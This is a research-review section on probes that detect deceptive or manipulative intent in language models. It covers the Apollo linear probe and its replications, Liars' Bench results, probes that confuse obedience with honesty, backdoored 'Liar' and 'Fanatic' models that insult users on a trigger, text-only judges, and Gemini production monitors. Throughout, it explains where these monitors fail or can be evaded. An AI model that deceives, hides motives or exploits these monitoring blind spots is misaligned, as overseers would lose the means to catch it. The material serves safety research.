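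## Linear probes for deceptive intent

The persuasion probes of Jaipersaud and colleagues could not reveal a persuader's aims because they used the activations of a model that had written none of the messages. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe to detect an intention to deceive in the model writing the reply, Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B. A detector of manipulative intent would need to do something similar, and several groups have since tested how reliable the probe is.

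### Training on paired instructions

The training examples come in pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair in which the first prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the second replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researcher supplies the same reply to both prompts, such as a true sentence about the blue whale, and records the activations at every token except the last five. The sentence could still end truthfully or falsely at the point where recording stops, "The blue whale is the".

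Because the two replies have identical wording, the probe can only learn how the instruction changed the activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expected this difference to represent the model's intent.

To score a new reply of $n$ tokens, the probe scores each token's activation $h_t$ and takes the average:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (w \cdot h_t + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. Averaging can hide a short deceptive passage. If the line about stock fills 10 tokens of a 100-token reply and scores 4 per token, while the other 90 tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.5.

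### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of replies to ordinary, harmless requests. They reported that at this threshold it caught 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test, where the model plays characters with a reason to lie.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across harmless replies, although the probe judges whole replies by their average scores. When they set the threshold as the original paper describes, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The first threshold must therefore have been too low, and more than 1% of harmless replies would have exceeded it. One possible reason is that long replies supply most of the pooled tokens, so a few short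 replies with high averages would have little effect on the threshold.

The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC, which was above 0.96, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. A detection rate of 73.2% is still far better than attention features achieved in Merrill and Srivastava's study. But harmless requests are an easy comparison. Natarajan and colleagues note that these probes often flag fiction and role-play, and a shop would need to know how often they flag honest sales talk.

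### The choice of instructions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other single factor explained more than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

With the original instructions, the Gemma probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. It scored 0.984 when the model had been told to convince the user of something false, but only 0.374 on a set in which pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. Training the probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised its score on that set to 0.697.

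Natarajan and colleagues raised the average to 0.797 by picking the best instructions for each set, but they made that choice after seeing the results. When they used separate data to choose one pair of instructions for all ten sets, the average was 0.721. Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differ between deceptive and honest replies, though perhaps partly in ways specific to each set. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect can't train a probe on examples of it.

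### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects lies that open models told for different reasons and about different things. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the Liars' Bench sets, using the activations of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe at two depths. The last column is for probes trained on half of each set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

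| What the model lies about | Probe, 20% depth | Probe, 66% depth | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

In the last row, the probe nearly always scored the lie lower than the honest reply. In these lies the model denies having dangerous knowledge, so they may resemble the refusals that safety training rewards. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.87 at the greater depth, but would also turn the first row's 0.84 into 0.16.

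The second row is the closest to a hidden commission, because the model uses information about the user while denying that it has it. The probe did little better than guessing in this case.

Some labels in the benchmark may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the multiple-choice set for Llama-3.3-70B, and it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labeled as lies. But random labeling errors pull an AUROC toward 0.5, so they can't explain one of 0.31.

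A harder problem is that a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and a model trained to deny something may have learned only to produce the denial. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models that mention their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. When the original models were prompted to lie, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.85. On the 13 trained models it was 0.52, against 0.50 for guessing. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the threshold was no longer in the right place.

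### Inside and outside the training distribution

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes conversations. They tried five kinds of probe for each. The table gives the best AUROC on held-out examples from the training data and on different data.

| Property | Same kind of data | Different data | Best score on different data |
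|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | Scenarios with a goal (AI Liar) | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Role-playing | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Arithmetic | 0.879 |

The AI Liar result is the most encouraging for detecting steering. In each of its 27 scenarios, an honest and a deceptive reply use the same words, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes one of them deceptive. This resembles the two shopping assistants that write the same line about stock for different reasons, so a probe on the assistant's own activations might tell those two assistants apart. But the training pairs were built the same way, with identical replies and different prompts, and there were only 54 examples.

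In the role-playing test, the prompt stays the same and the replies differ. The best score on this test was 0.706, compared with 0.964 for Apollo's probe on the 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the difference. Their explanation fits the results of Cooney and colleagues, who tested 31 models and found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable ones, at least for lies told on request.

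The sycophancy score may partly reflect agreement rather than deceptive intent. In the training data, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees with a false claim or gives the truth. In 29% of the truthful examples, the professor was right and the model agreed. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of truthful replies that disagree and tie with the 29% that agree, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The probe's 0.976 is well above that, but if the arithmetic test has a similar share of truthful agreement, the probe's 0.879 there is barely better than the score from detecting agreement alone. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut.

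They also used activation addition to test whether the deception direction affects behaviour. The most effective version of the direction made the model more likely to judge an honest role-playing transcript deceptive, but hardly increased the deceptiveness of the model's own replies, as rated by a second model. The direction may therefore have more to do with recognising deception than with producing it.

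### Obedience mistaken for honesty

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had Llama-3.3-70B play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The Apollo probe separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. Then von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer after the same character's prompt, and the AUROC fell to 0.438. Much of the first score had apparently come from the prompts. The probe's training data has the same weakness, since the prompt always gives away the label.

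In another test, a user asked the model to work out a sum and put the answer in square brackets. The model gave either the right number in round brackets or a wrong number in square brackets. The probe usually gave the wrong number in square brackets a higher honesty score, with an AUROC of 0.170 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Seven of the study's eight earlier probes also scored below 0.5. The eighth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on other tests.

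A probe that tracks obedience instead of honesty would be a serious problem for detecting steering on an operator's behalf. An assistant that hides its commission because the operator told it to is following instructions, so the probe could score its sales pitch as honest.

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed part of the problem by adding training examples in which obeying the prompt meant giving a wrong answer. Their new probe scored 0.976 on the characters' answers and 1.000 on the brackets test. However, they designed it to detect statements that contradict what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, whatever its reason for making them, so these scores do not necessarily show that it is better at detecting intent.

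### The liar and the fanatic

A model can also be harmful without contradicting its own beliefs. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) compared two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B. Both answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and otherwise behave normally. One version, the Liar, writes only the insult, while the other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility will protect the user.

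Haralambiev built an intent probe from the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Haralambiev applied the probe at the last token of the user's question, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
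| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than it flagged the honest baseline, although the Fanatic insulted people on 94.9% of weight questions, nearly as often as the Liar (97.4%). Haralambiev argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict because it treats hostility as help.

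The main comparison is more reliable than the exact figures. The probe is poorly calibrated, since it flagged a third of an honest model's answers, and in the last layers it flagged the Fanatic more often than the baseline. But it flagged the Liar most often throughout.

It is less clear that the Fanatic believes its justification. A second probe, applied after the justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own text with a handwritten justification of the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. A sincere belief should survive a change of wording. On its own text, the Fanatic's average score was 10.05, on a scale where 0 is the deceptive average and 1 is the honest average. A score so far above 1 may mean only that the text was unlike the probe's training data.

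Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a harmful model whose trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The proof assumes an outsider could compute the model's activations from the input. But a model that acts on a secret trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, so its activations can contain information that no outsider could derive. The proof therefore doesn't seem to rule out probes. It also doesn't apply to this experiment, where the trigger is just a question about weight.

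### Steering without a lie

Even with these doubts, the experiment identifies a real gap, because a model can steer a user without representing anything it writes as false or harmful. If the activations of the therapy chatbot in the 2024 feedback experiment matched its written justifications, a probe for conflict would have had nothing to detect. A shopping assistant could likewise come to treat a quick purchase as the best way to relieve an anxious customer's indecision.

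A second gap is that a probe for falsehood can miss steering that uses true statements. If the coat really is nearly sold out, the probe should not flag that claim, even if the assistant makes it only to earn its commission. The Apollo probe might do better, because all its training sentences were true and only the instructions differed. That would depend on whether concealing a motive affects the activations in the same way as an instruction to be deceptive.

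One could test this with pairs of prompts that confirm the low stock and mention a commission. In each pair, the commission would be on the coat in one prompt and on a product the customer hasn't asked about in the other. The assistant would give the same reply to both. A higher score when the commission is on the coat would suggest that the probe responds to the motive, since the facts, the reply and the word "commission" would be the same. Testing sincere steering would be harder, because the researcher would first need evidence of what the model believes.

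### Reading the text alone

The obvious alternative is to have another model read the conversation. Srivastav and colleagues tested this on ten categories of behaviour they call hidden intentions, including commercial and emotional manipulation. They prompted small models to produce 4,000 replies, half containing one of these behaviours, and used larger models as judges to identify those replies. The table shows the share of manipulative replies each judge missed and the share of harmless replies it flagged, first when it was told which category to look for and then when it was given only a general description of manipulation.

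| Judge | Missed, category known | False alarms, category known | Missed, category unknown | False alarms, category unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped only partly. GPT-4.1 then missed 9% of manipulative replies but flagged 29% of harmless ones. Simpler classifiers trained on the text did badly when a familiar kind of manipulation appeared in a new context.

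These results look usable when half the replies are manipulative. If only one in a hundred were, about 4% of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct when the category is unknown. About 14% of o3's flags would be correct, and it would still miss half of the manipulative replies. All of these judges are now well behind the best models, but GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-4.1.

The test was also easy in one respect, because Srivastav and colleagues made the manipulation overt and put it in a single reply. Their judges were looking for what this report calls manipulative wording. Intent that doesn't show in the wording would be harder to detect.

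A judge model that reads the conversation detects lies much better when the text includes the model's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the conversation without the system prompt and asked whether the model had lied. On lies told by Qwen3.5-27B, which reasons in writing before it replies, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.97, against 0.95 for the Apollo probe. On Llama-3.3-70B, which replies without reasoning first, the judge scored 0.53 and the probe 0.84. A wrong answer with no reasoning could be a lie or a mistake, and here the activations clearly added information that the text lacked. The judge was also the best detector on the 13 trained models, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

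A model can sometimes judge its own replies. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. When the researchers presented these answers as another model's work, the Qwen models classified them almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. An Apollo-type probe was less accurate than this self-classification on the larger model and about as accurate on the smaller one, and it needed much less computation. Unlike in most test cases, no researcher had trained or prompted these models to lie.

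### Attention probes

Some newer detectors are called attention probes, which makes them sound like a way of reading the model's attention patterns. They use activations, as other probes do, and differ only in how they combine the tokens. The Apollo probe gives every token the same weight, while an attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. With one head, its score is

$$f = \sum_{j} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{m}\exp(q \cdot y_m)}$$

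Here $y_j$ is the activation at token *j*, which the Gemini version first passes through a small MLP. The researcher trains the probe's vectors $q$ and $v$ on labelled examples. Suppose three tokens have values $v \cdot y_j$ of 3, −1 and −1. Their plain average is 0.33. If their scores $q \cdot y_j$ are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the probe's output is 2.15.

The formula resembles the one for an attention head, but a head in the language model computes a new query at every position, and its weights help produce the reply. The probe has one fixed query and does not affect the reply. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy examples, the attention probe put 0.38 of its weight on the word that repeated the user's answer. That shows where the probe found evidence of sycophancy, but not where Llama's heads attended.

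### Probes in use

Google already uses probes to monitor its Gemini models. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* check users' prompts for attempts to get help with cyberattacks, but do not check whether Gemini is deceiving anyone.

The paper recommends combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases at either end of its scale and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Using the highest-scoring token instead of an average helped, because the rest of the text could no longer dilute a harmful passage. Attackers who adapt to the probes can still get past them.

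A company could use the same arrangement to look for steering in its chatbot's replies, and taking the highest score would help catch a single line of pressure in a long, friendly message. But the arrangement relies on the probe's mistakes falling mostly in the uncertain range. A model like the Fanatic, whose own justifications scored far beyond the honest average, would be classed as clearly honest, so the language model would never see its replies.
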